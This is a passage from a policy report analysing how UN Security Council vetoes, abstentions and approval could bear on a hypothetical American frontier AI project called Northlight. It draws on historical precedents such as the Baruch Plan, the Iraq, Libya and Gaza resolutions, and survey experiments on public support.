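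An end date reverses the advantage, because any permanent member can then end the measure by blocking its renewal. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have closed the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there the following April. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, won three votes; the United States voted against it and eleven members abstained. The mandate expired the next day, although neither draft would have ended it so soon.

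A two-year approval for Northlight would give China and Russia the same opportunity. The United States might hesitate to admit inspectors in exchange for protection that a rival could let lapse while the project was still running. China would have good reason to refuse a permanent approval of a system that would keep changing.

Drafters can avoid both problems by writing a different voting rule into the resolution. The snapback provision for Iran did this by ending sanctions relief unless the Council voted to continue it. The commission that paid claims arising from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had a governing council with the same fifteen members as the Security Council, but it could decide by nine votes, with no veto. A similar body could suspend Northlight's approval if inspectors reported a concealed training run. But the United States would have to agree to that arrangement at the start,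 and the Soviet Union rejected a comparable proposal, the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have removed the veto over punishing violations of atomic energy controls.

### The Baruch Plan and the duty to abstain

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. Baruch wanted swift punishment for states that broke the rules, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

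The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He rejected any weakening of the veto, which the Soviet government regarded as a foundation of the UN. The veto also protected the Soviet Union in practice, because its rivals had a comfortable majority on the Council and could otherwise have authorised action to punish it whenever they judged that it had cheated, while the United States still had the only bombs. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan that December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. When a resolution approving the commission's work reached the Security Council in June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed it.

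Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the proposals that Baruch adapted, thought the veto clause was not worth the trouble. He believed that no treaty clause could punish a great power that cheated, and that the useful safeguard was early warning. His argument is at least as strong for AI. If inspectors could tell Beijing that Northlight had automated its research, China would benefit from the warning even if the Council could never act on their report.

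In 1946 the United States, which had the lead in atomic weapons, asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto. In Northlight's case, China would be asking the leading country to give up its veto, and could quote Baruch in support.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter already contains a weaker version of Baruch's rule. It requires Security Council members to abstain from Chapter VI votes on their own disputes. Members obeyed it eight times between 1946 and 1951. Compliance was rare after that, and the legal scholar Enrico Milano, whom Security Council Report cites, counted sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did comply in June 1960, when it declined to vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

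In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member invoked the rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been protecting their own freedom to vote in future disputes. Governments have complained more since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In a November 2025 debate on working methods, nine states from outside the Council, some speaking for larger groups, called for members to observe the rule, but no Council member did.

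Even if members strictly observed the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, it would not apply to decisions under Chapter VII. The drafters left these out deliberately, because enforcement might require the great powers to send their own forces, or might be directed at one of them. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the sponsoring governments said that the permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had disagreed with. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up his copy of the draft after telling the smaller states that if they defeated the veto, they would have torn up the Charter.

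If the United States and China were in a dispute over Northlight, the abstention rule would let the other thirteen members recommend inspection, but not order it, by nine votes, provided that Russia, France and Britain did not veto it. Each government could still argue that it was entitled to vote, either because the Council had not made the formal finding of a dispute that the Namibia opinion requires, or because the draft did not specify a chapter. Drafters often leave the chapter vague to win votes.

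### Going through the General Assembly

Supporters of a blocked project could turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950 to get round Soviet vetoes over Korea. It allows the Assembly to take up a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Nine Council members can refer the matter in a procedural vote, which can't be vetoed, and a majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council has used the procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has invoked it five times. The procedure is no longer strictly necessary, since the Assembly now meets throughout the year and often debates matters that are before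 the Council.

An Assembly endorsement would give Northlight little legal authority because the Assembly can only recommend. A state that sabotaged the project would not breach a Security Council decision, and Article 103 would not override conflicting treaties. Willing states can still act on a recommendation. The Council of Europe created a register of war damage in Ukraine six months after the Assembly recommended one.

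A large majority in the General Assembly could add more to perceived legitimacy than a Security Council vote, because it would represent far more than fifteen governments. Northlight's sponsors might struggle to win such a majority, though. The AI text that an Assembly committee approved in November 2026 won 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, short of the two-thirds it would need in an emergency session, even though it did not favour any one project.

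The General Assembly cannot provide a rival's acceptance, because sponsors would turn to it when a rival had already refused. In November 1948 it approved the plan for international atomic control by a large majority, over Soviet opposition, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following August. In March 2022 it deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine, and Russia continued the war.

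Since April 2022 the Assembly's president has also had to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. Members who cast the veto go to the front of the speakers' list. They need not explain themselves, but through the end of 2025 every one of them had chosen to speak. The debate does not override the veto. After China and Russia blocked the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel in September 2026, China's delegate, Sun Lei, told the Assembly that his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

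The rule has not obviously discouraged vetoes. Sievers and Daws count seventeen drafts and three amendments that permanent members vetoed between the rule's adoption and September 2025. The rule would help an AI project by drawing out the reasons for a veto. If China vetoed Northlight, it would probably have to say in public whether it objected to the secrecy, the exclusion of Chinese engineers or the idea of an approved project, and the sponsors could revise the draft accordingly. The debate could not make the project lawful or win China's acceptance, and it might damage Northlight's reputation if many governments took China's side.

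### Whether the vetoes make the Council useless

A sceptic could conclude that the Council is the wrong place to take an AI project. The two governments whose acceptance matters most can block any text, so, given the record of 2025 and 2026, it is reasonable to expect that the Council will either do nothing or approve a text with too little substance to be worth blocking.

The forecast is about how often the Council will approve, but the case for seeking approval rests on what other governments could infer from it. China can veto a Council resolution but cannot block an endorsement by the G7, a group of rich democracies, so only the Council's approval would be evidence of China's attitude. If China voted for a resolution giving Northlight protection in exchange for inspection, a third government could infer that Beijing preferred this to an unregulated race. In the worked example, the inference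 could be more specific: China had come to think Northlight would probably win, or had received a concession elsewhere. The same reasoning is developed in theories of why approval is informative when it comes from a body whose approval is hard to win.

Letting a resolution pass is stronger evidence of a government's intentions when the text requires that government to give up more. China would give up little by allowing the Council to "welcome" Northlight, so that decision would be weak evidence of its intentions, but accepting a binding duty not to sabotage the project would be a serious concession.

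The inference is also weaker for China than for the United States. China has not cast a veto without Russia this century, so it might let an American project through only because Russia did not object and it did not want to be the sole opponent. American acceptance of a Chinese-led project would be harder to explain this way, since the United States vetoed two drafts in 2025 that all fourteen other members supported.

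## Whether an abstention counts as acceptance

If the Security Council ever approved an American frontier AI project, China would be more likely to abstain than to vote in favour, and the sponsors would be tempted to call the abstention consent. The Council endorsed the American plan for Gaza on 17 November 2025, with China and Russia abstaining. President Trump predicted the vote would go down as "one of the biggest approvals" in UN history (Walton and Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *UN Security Council votes for US resolution on the Gaza peace plan*). The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China "did not support" the resolution, according to TASS.

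### How "concurring votes" came to allow abstention

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which on a plain reading means that all five must vote in favour. The future permanent members gave that impression at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and some early legal commentators agreed, as Sievers and Daws (2020) recount in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*. But in private, the five were still debating what effect a voluntary abstention would have.

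The Council soon began adopting resolutions on which a permanent member had abstained. On 29 April 1946 the Soviet delegate noted that if he voted against a draft on Spain he "would make its adoption impossible". He abstained, and the Council adopted it as Resolution 4. By the end of 1948 each of the other four permanent members had also abstained on a resolution that passed: Britain and France on Indonesia, China on Kashmir and the United States on Palestine. On 1 August 1947 the British delegate said he would abstain but did not want this treated as a veto. The Council's president, Syria's delegate, replied that it was "now jurisprudence in the Security Council" that an abstention was not a veto. He read "concurring votes" to mean the votes of those permanent members who took part, and no member challenged him.

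The abstention doctrine faced a serious challenge in 1966, after the Council had grown from eleven members to fifteen. A white minority government in Southern Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain, and Resolution 221 authorised Britain to use force to stop tankers from bringing it oil through Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. France and the Soviet Union abstained. According to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting, Portugal argued that governments had accepted the doctrine only for the old Council and only for decisions outside Chapter VII. The old Council needed seven votes and had only six elected members, so nothing could pass if all five permanent members abstained. The ten elected members of the new Council could pass a resolution by themselves. South Africa also questioned the resolution's validity. The Secretary-General replied that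 only the Council could interpret the rule authoritatively, but that a study by UN lawyers did not support Portugal.

*The Practice of Voluntary Abstentions by Permanent Members of the Security Council* (1967), by the UN's legal counsel, Constantin Stavropoulos, defended the Council's practice of adopting resolutions when a permanent member abstains. Lawyers already cited this practice as a classic example of how the parties' later conduct can affect a treaty's meaning. Stavropoulos listed more than eighty resolutions adopted this way and pointed out that the General Assembly had relied on some of them. In 1955 the Council recommended sixteen countries, including Portugal, for UN membership in a single resolution, on which two permanent members abstained.

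The American scholar Leo Gross did not accept that custom had amended Article 27(3) to require nine votes "without the negative vote of any of the permanent members". *Voting in the Security Council* (1968) pointed out that the states that enlarged the Council had kept the phrase "concurring votes" and had not tried to clarify the effect of an abstention. Stavropoulos thought the practical effect was the same whether one called the practice interpretation or modification. The difference matters in law, because the Charter has its own amendment procedure, which requires all five permanent members to ratify the change. A doubt about whether the Council had validly decided something was also a doubt about whether Article 25 obliged states to obey.

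In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice settled whether a permanent member's abstention blocks a Security Council resolution. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members abstained on it. The Court replied that Council members, especially the permanent ones, had "consistently and uniformly" treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, that this practice had continued unchanged after the Council was enlarged, and that UN members had generally accepted it.

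The situation that worried Portugal has since occurred. In December 1973 the Council adopted Resolution 344, on a Middle East conference, with the votes of its ten elected members, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. In January 2020 France was the only permanent member to vote for a resolution on aid crossings into Syria. The ten elected members could therefore approve Northlight, the invented American project, while all five permanent members abstained. The approval would be legally valid but poor evidence that any major power supported the project.

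### Bound without agreeing

A binding Council decision binds a state that abstained as fully as one that voted in favour. Sierra Leone's representative explained at the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025), where the Gaza vote took place, that the Council can create obligations because of "the consent already given by all Members" to carry out its decisions. States give that consent by belonging to the UN. If China abstained on a Chapter VII decision protecting Northlight, the Charter would still oblige it not to sabotage the project.

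In the Namibia opinion, the Court wrote that an abstaining member "does not signify its objection to the approval of what is being proposed". It was explaining why an abstention is not a veto, since a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution has only to vote against it. The sentence does not show that an abstaining member agrees with the resolution, because a government can let the Council adopt a text and still object to most of what is in it.

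The law infers consent from conduct more carefully through acquiescence, which is consent inferred from a state's silence or inaction when the circumstances called for a reaction. The leading case is *Temple of Preah Vihear*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1962. A 1904 treaty between France, which then controlled Cambodia, and Siam, now Thailand, set a frontier along the watershed. French officers drew a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side, although Thailand later argued that the watershed put it in Siam. Siam received the map in 1908 and did not object. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for more copies. When the prince visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him with the French flag flying, and again Siam did not protest. The Court found, by nine votes to three, that the temple was in Cambodia, reasoning that Siam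 should have reacted within a reasonable time if it disagreed with the map.

An abstention in the Council meets part of this test. The abstaining state knows what the Council is proposing, and a vote clearly calls for a reaction. But a state that explains its reservations when it abstains has not been silent on those points. Its silence on other points is easier to treat as acceptance. Suppose China abstained on Northlight, complained that the inspection terms were vague, and did not question the Council's power to approve an AI project. China would find it hard to argue five years later that the Council had lacked that power.

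The short timescale is another obstacle. Siam failed to object for decades, but a frontier AI project might reach its goal within two or three years. A court would hesitate to find acquiescence in so short a period, especially by a state that had declined to vote in favour.

### Iraq and Libya

Resolution 678, which authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, passed on 29 November 1990 with twelve votes in favour. Cuba and Yemen voted against it and China abstained (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)*, 1990). The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that thirteen of the fifteen members sent ministers to vote. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said the resolution's phrase "all necessary means" in effect allowed military action, which was contrary to China's position. But China also wanted Iraq to withdraw, so it would not vote against the resolution.

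The next day Qian met President George H. W. Bush at the White House, although Washington had suspended high-level visits after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989. American officials had lobbied hard for China's vote, and the meeting looks like part of what they offered in return. China sent no troops to the coalition that fought Iraq, but it did not obstruct the war, and in April 1991 it voted for the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. China came close to accepting that war, but it did not accept the 2003 invasion, and it rejected the American claim that the old authorisation still applied.

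On 17 March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Resolution 1973 passed with ten votes, while China, Russia, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) summarises the speeches. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. China's ambassador also said that China's questions had gone unanswered, but that it had let the text through out of regard for what the Arab League and the African Union wanted. Germany, a NATO member, saw great risks and said it would contribute no forces.

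NATO's air campaign continued until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China complained that the alliance had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to overthrow a government. In October they also vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, and Churkin told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience.

Their legal complaint was weaker than their political one. The Council had authorised force in broad terms and expressly excluded only foreign occupation. Churkin had asked about limits, so Russia knew they were unclear when it let the text through. An abstaining state that asks for a limit and does not get one has little protection if the sponsors later go beyond the limit it wanted. The main consequence for the sponsors was that Russia and China were less willing to let the next resolution pass. If the United States stretched an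 approval for Northlight in the same way, it could expect vetoes on later AI resolutions.

### Gaza and the Red Sea

Resolution 2803, on Gaza, is closer to what an American AI project would need, because the Council approved a body designed by one permanent member and chaired by that member's president. Thirteen members voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025), the Council welcomed the establishment of the Board of Peace, authorised it and an international force until the end of 2027, and asked the Board for a written report every six months.

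Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said Russia "simply could not support" the text. In his view, the Council was giving its blessing while relying only on "Washington's honour", without knowing how the Board or the force would work. Three days earlier, *Comment by the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the UN* (2025) had argued that the Council needed tools for "accountability and control". Russia had prepared a rival draft but did not submit it, because the Palestinian Authority and many Arab and Muslim states supported the American one. Nebenzia said that responsibility for the plan now lay with its drafters and supporters, and that nobody could say Russia had not warned them.

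China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected that the text was vague about the Board's structure and membership, gave Palestinians too small a role, left the UN with little oversight, and came to a vote less than two weeks after its introduction. Fu said China abstained because of the fragile situation, the need to maintain the ceasefire, and the positions of Palestine and the countries of the region. Most of these objections would apply to Northlight with little change. China would want to know who sat on the project's board, which countries could join, and what the Council would learn about its work.

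Members that voted in favour also had reservations. Denmark had wanted more clarity about the Board and the force, and Pakistan said the sponsor had left out some of its important suggestions. An explanation of vote can therefore matter as much as the vote itself. In a statement its foreign ministry published the following week, China urged the countries concerned to report promptly to the Council. China was relying on the resolution to make demands of the sponsor, which implies that it accepted the resolution as valid, even if it did not accept the merits of the plan.

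The stakes were lower on 14 July 2026, when the Council adopted Resolution 2826 by the same margin, with China and Russia again abstaining. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to keep reporting monthly for another six months on attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, on Red Sea shipping. Russia saw no value in the reports because there had been no recent attacks on commercial ships, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Secretary-General's Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea* (2026).

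China had a different concern, that the resolutions would be used to justify force. The United States had launched military operations in Yemen after the Council first asked for the reports in January 2024. According to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026), China's delegate insisted that neither the original resolution nor its extensions had authorised force, and that no country should "misinterpret or abuse" them. Under the Kosovo opinion, such statements can help a court to interpret a resolution. China could therefore abstain and still create evidence that the request for reports did not authorise force, though it was only one of fifteen members.

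### What the abstentions meant

The explanations and later conduct suggest that abstention has served at least three purposes, which can overlap.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Permanent members abstaining | Most plausible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678, Iraq (1990) | 12–2–1 | China | Tolerance at a price |
| 1973, Libya (2011) | 10–0–5 | China, Russia | Distance without the cost of a veto |
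| 2803, Gaza (2025) | 13–0–2 | China, Russia | Distance without the cost of a veto, with objections on the record |
| 2826, Red Sea (2026) | 13–0–2 | China, Russia | Objection on the record |

An abstention given in exchange for something comes closest to acceptance, because the abstaining state could lose what it received if it obstructed the project. It is also the hardest kind to prove, because governments seldom publish such bargains and a state that has made one has good reason to present its decision as a matter of principle. The evidence that China made a bargain in 1990 is circumstantial, and Qian Qichen's stated reasons could explain its abstention without one.

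A state that abstains to keep its distance would prefer the draft to fail but does not want the blame for stopping it. In both the Libyan and Gaza votes, China cited the wishes of countries in the region, which a veto would have offended. An AI project has no obvious region whose wishes would carry the same weight. Northlight's sponsors might instead offer computing power or medical research to many developing countries, whose governments could then ask China not to block the resolution. China's abstention would then be evidence of its relations with those governments, and weaker evidence of its attitude to the project.

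An abstention gives the least reason to infer acceptance when the state also puts an objection on the record. The state may let the resolution pass because it requires very little, while using its speech to limit what others can do with the text.

### A Chinese abstention on Northlight

If the Council adopted the Chapter VII clause for Northlight, with its ban on sabotage and duty to admit inspectors, while China abstained, some conclusions would follow immediately.

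| Question | What China's abstention would establish |
|---|---|
| Is the resolution valid? | Yes, if nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against |
| Must China refrain from sabotaging Northlight? | Yes, because the clause is binding |
| Did China prefer letting the text pass to vetoing it? | Yes, at the time of the vote |
| Does China regard the project as rightful? | No |
| Does China accept the American reading of the terms? | No, especially if it stated its own |
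| Has China given up its own frontier projects? | No |
| Will China obey the ban or vote to renew it? | No |

Saying that an abstention does not count as acceptance means only that China's abstention would not establish that it accepts the inspections. China might still privately welcome them, and its explanation of vote might give some sign of that.

If China abstained on the binding clause, the abstention would be informative even if China criticised the text at length, because it could have blocked the duty by voting against it. An abstention on an endorsement would prove less, since China would be giving up little.

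The same conclusions would apply to an American abstention on a Chinese project, but past American abstentions suggest two further problems. In December 2016 the outgoing Obama administration abstained on Resolution 2334, in which the Council condemned Israeli settlements in occupied territory. In 2019 the Trump administration declared that the settlements were not in themselves contrary to international law. A project's sponsors would therefore have to consider how long an American abstention would reflect American policy. In March 2024 the United States abstained on Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, and then described the resolution as non-binding. China would be wise to insist on the word "decides" and an explicit reference to Chapter VII, so that the United States could not let the project through and then deny any duty towards it.

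### What would confirm or cancel acceptance

If China abstained, its later participation would be the best sign that it had come to accept Northlight. It might send inspectors, let its companies supply equipment, or vote to renew the approval. Each step would require some sacrifice, which a government that expected to sabotage the project would have less reason to make. Sending inspectors would be the most ambiguous sign, since they could also collect intelligence.

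The effect of a protest would depend on what China objected to. If China wrote to the Council that the project was unlawful and that it had never accepted it, the case for acceptance would fail. If it complained that Northlight had denied access to inspectors, it would be relying on the approval's terms, much as it relied on Resolution 2803 when it asked for reports on Gaza. China could make that complaint while accepting the approved project and objecting only to how the Americans were running it. To avoid any suggestion of acquiescence, China would have to object promptly to what it rejected and repeat the objection if the project expanded.

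Open interference would rule out any inference of acceptance, though the legal duty would continue. If investigators traced secret sabotage of Northlight's training data to a Chinese agency and Beijing denied it, the denial would suggest that China still recognised the ban, or at least did not want to be seen breaking it. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1986 Nicaragua ruling, when it said that a state that excuses its conduct under an exception to a rule tends to confirm the rule. But the sabotage would show that China did not tolerate the project, which is what the project's sponsors would most need to know.

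Silence and inaction would be weak evidence of acquiescence at first, but stronger evidence over time. Regular renewals would keep that evidence from building up if China abstained each time and repeated its reservations, as it did over the Red Sea reports. An approval with an end date would therefore show China's attitude more often, but would make acquiescence harder to establish.

The sponsors could also ask for a promise with the abstention. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. No treaty or reply from another state was necessary, because France had shown that it intended to be bound. If China's foreign minister told the Council that China would not interfere with Northlight while inspectors had full access, and clearly meant to be bound, that statement could bind China even if it abstained.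 It would also be far better evidence of acceptance than the abstention, because it would specify what China would tolerate and on what condition.

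## Why Council approval might matter, and what surveys find

Even if China promised not to interfere with Northlight, the fictional American project, about 190 other governments would still have to decide whether to sell it equipment, host its data centres, join it or campaign against it. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about why a Council vote should influence such decisions, given that a powerful state can usually act without one.

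### Why seek approval at all

The modern discussion starts with Claude's *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966), which described the UN as a dispenser of "politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. On this view, approval is valuable because governments treat it as valuable, and it is more valuable when more governments give it. This describes the effect of approval but doesn't explain why a government that disliked a project should care about it.

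In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), Thomas Franck, the legal scholar who commented on the Lockerbie case, argued that states feel a pull to comply with a rule if it is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike and was made through an accepted procedure. A resolution that approved Northlight by name would have trouble treating like cases alike, since a laboratory in Shanghai that offered the same inspections would have good reason to complain. The Council could avoid this by approving any project that met published conditions, even if Northlight were the only one to apply.

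In *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, Hurd argues that what matters is whether governments believe an institution is legitimate, an argument he extended in his book *After Anarchy* (2007). A government that thinks the Council is entitled to decide will tend to go along with decisions it dislikes. Hurd's main case is the sanctions on Libya over Lockerbie. Both sides appealed to due process, the presumption of innocence and respect for international organisations, but drew opposite conclusions. Libya had lost at the International Court of Justice in 1992, but it persuaded many governments that its suspects would not get a fair trial in Scotland or the United States. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions, which were still legally binding, unless Washington and London accepted a trial in a neutral country. Two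 months later Washington and London agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Support for Northlight could weaken in the same way if governments decided that its inspections were a formality.

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, observes that since the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval for using force would harm them, even though the Council is not a court and its members vote according to their interests. He argues that governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of an intervention more than they want an independent judgement of its merits. When one state is much stronger than the others, the others need a shared idea of when it has gone too far and should be resisted, and agreement in the Council gives them one. Voeten treats this agreement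 as a pact among the leading powers about which uses of power they will tolerate.

Voeten's pact comes closest to what this report calls rival acceptance, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Voeten was writing about a world with one superpower, while the AI race has two leading contenders. Such a pact also depends on habit, and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 without the Council's authorisation.

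### Approval as a costly signal

Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), objects that most writers use "legitimacy" loosely and cannot say how approval produces support. He proposes that it does so by conveying information. A state that takes its plan to the Council gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain, loses time and exposes itself to scrutiny. A state with aggressive aims would be unwilling to accept these burdens, so accepting them reassures foreign leaders. Foreign publics, who know less about the plan, use the Council's approval as a shortcut to judge whether the plan serves anyone besides the state proposing it.

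The Council's approval can be informative to outsiders because its members disagree so much. A coalition of the willing by definition consists of states that already share the leader's views, so outsiders learn little from its support. Thompson's example is the Gulf War. The administration of George H. W. Bush went to the Council at every stage, and one official conceded that these efforts "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity". Almost forty countries sent personnel, and Japan alone gave more than $10 billion.

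The signal would work for Northlight only if a government that planned to cheat would choose not to apply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the Council's endorsement is worth 6 points to the United States and that it would lose 1 point by admitting inspectors if it meant to respect the terms. If it were planning a concealed training run, it might expect to lose 9 points, because the inspectors would probably find out. Only a government that meant to comply would then apply, so others could infer good faith from the application. If the inspectors could visit only sites that the United States declared, a government planning to cheat might expect to lose only 3 points. Both kinds of government would then apply, and others could not infer good faith from the application.

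The signal works only if approval is worth more than the burden its conditions place on an honest government, but less than the burden they place on a dishonest one. A more valuable approval therefore needs stricter conditions. If the Council added a ban on sabotage and doubled the value of its approval to 12 points, even the good inspectors in the example would no longer deter a dishonest government.

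Thompson's theory applies to third parties and explicitly excludes the target of the coercion, which already has strong reasons to resist. In a race to build frontier AI, China is closer to a target than to a bystander, so his theory is more useful for predicting how Brazil or Malaysia would react than how China would.

### What each account implies for Northlight

| Account | All fifteen members vote for it | China abstains | China vetoes it |
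|---|---|---|---|
| Collective approval (Claude) | The strongest endorsement available | An endorsement with a visible gap | No endorsement, though a large majority still has some political value |
| Clear rules and fair procedure (Franck) | Persuasive if the terms are clear and open to other projects | Equally persuasive, since the procedure was regular | No rule for anyone to follow |
| Belief in the Council's authority (Hurd) | Even reluctant governments feel they should comply | Much the same, unless China denies the Council's right to decide | No authority for the project to draw on, but no prohibition either |
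| Pact among great powers (Voeten) | The major powers will tolerate the project | China will probably tolerate it, within limits | Expect resistance |
| Costly signal (Thompson) | Reassuring if the United States accepted real constraints | Nearly as reassuring, on the same condition | Asking showed some restraint, but going ahead anyway would undo it |

The four accounts would judge two hypothetical votes on Northlight differently. In the first, all five permanent members and four elected members vote in favour, and the other six abstain. In the second, fourteen members vote in favour and China abstains. By Claude's reasoning the second vote counts for more, because more governments approved. By Voeten's the first does, because every major power approved. Franck's account gives no reason to prefer either, and by Thompson's the answer depends on what the United States conceded to get the votes.

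Terrence Chapman, an American political scientist, argues that support from a state that usually objects can convince audiences that a policy is worth backing, while they learn little from its opposition because they expected it. A Chinese vote for Northlight would therefore be impressive, and a Chinese veto would be close to meaningless. The reverse holds for friends and allies, so a French veto would be alarming.

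### American wars and their supporters

The oldest quantitative test, *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004), examined changes in US presidents' approval ratings during every militarised dispute between states from 1945 to 2001. When the Council supported the proposed use of force, the president's rating rose by up to 9 points more, after controlling for other factors. Other UN actions and the decisions of regional security organisations made no significant difference.

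Those 9 points are the most that Council approval could account for, and it may account for less. The Council tends to approve the clearest cases, such as the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait, which Americans might have supported anyway. It also approved very little during the Cold War, so the estimate must depend heavily on the 1990s. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) notes that scholars have not agreed on whether the rally effect itself is real or when it is strongest.

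Foreign governments have also behaved differently with and without a resolution. Turkey let the American-led coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, when the Council had authorised the war, and refused in 2003, when the Council had not. Both cases involved the same neighbour and the same enemy, but Turkish politics had changed a good deal in between.

Survey experiments avoid the problem of selection by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) combined ordinary survey data with an experiment on a hypothetical American intervention. They concluded that UN authorisation helps to win majority support among Republicans but is essential to winning it among Democrats. In *Unpacking the Cues*, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago later sought to separate the effect of UN backing from that of NATO backing.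 Their story was a Trump administration proposal for a safe zone in Syria, and respondents' confidence in Trump appeared to affect how they responded to foreign support.

The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also found that Council approval raised American support for war. Researchers have since tested one explanation, that people see a resolution as a public commitment their country should honour. If that is right, the effect should be greatest in states that voted in favour, and the Chinese public would have little to feel committed to if China abstained.

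### Who says no

Two studies most closely match the choices Northlight's sponsors would face, because they vary both whether the Council approves and how it votes.

Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, tested Chapman's argument in Japan. They surveyed 2,149 people in September 2014 and 1,257 in January 2018. All respondents read that the army of an oil-producing Middle Eastern country was massacring protesters and that the United States had asked the Council to authorise force. Depending on the version, the Council fully supported the request, one named permanent member vetoed it, or the United States withdrew the draft. In every version, the United States went ahead alongside other countries.

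Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, asked why governments work so hard for unanimity when nine votes are enough. By his count, 89 per cent of resolutions between 1989 and 2014 were unanimous. He gave 3,824 American adults two stories, one about an invasion and one about a genocide. Some read that the Council had authorised American action unanimously, and some that it had authorised the action with three small countries near the crisis voting against. Others read that Russia had vetoed the action, or that most countries had opposed it.

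The table shows the percentage in each group who supported American military action.

| What the Council did | US, invasion | US, genocide | Japan, 2014 | Japan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved with full support | 75 | 85 | 52 | 63 |
| Approved, three small states against | 65 | 79 | | |
| Blocked by Russia | 62 | 76 | 51 | |
| Blocked by China | | | 48 | |
| Blocked by Britain | | | 41 | |
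| Blocked by France | | | 38 | 45 |
| Did not approve, most countries opposed | 54 | 74 | | |
| Did not vote, US withdrew the draft | | | 36 | 35 |

In Japan, a French veto reduced support for the United States by 14 points in 2014 and 18 in 2018, while the effects of Chinese and Russian vetoes were too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier Japanese experiment, Tago and Maki Ikeda also found that Chinese and Russian vetoes made no difference. Among American respondents, however, a Russian veto reduced support by 13 points in the invasion story and 9 in the genocide story.

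The two countries' results may conflict less than they seem. Each Japanese group had a little over 300 people, so the four-point gap between full support and a Chinese veto has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The genocide story is also the closer match to the massacre the Japanese respondents read about. Finally, Matsumura and Tago told all their respondents that the American public and Congress strongly supported the operation, which may have reduced the effect of a veto.

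Sponsors usually avoid an embarrassing defeat by withdrawing the draft, but in the Japanese figures, support was 12 points lower after a withdrawal than after a Chinese veto. In Matsumura and Tago's withdrawal scenario, the draft also lacked a majority and the United States bypassed the Council, so the lower support may reflect the missing majority more than the withdrawal. Either way, Northlight's reputation in friendly countries would probably suffer less from a Chinese veto in a vote of fourteen to one than from a draft that never came to a vote.

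That advice applies only to the public in friendly countries. Japanese respondents could discount a Chinese veto because they expected it, but a government trying to judge whether China would sabotage the project should take the veto very seriously.

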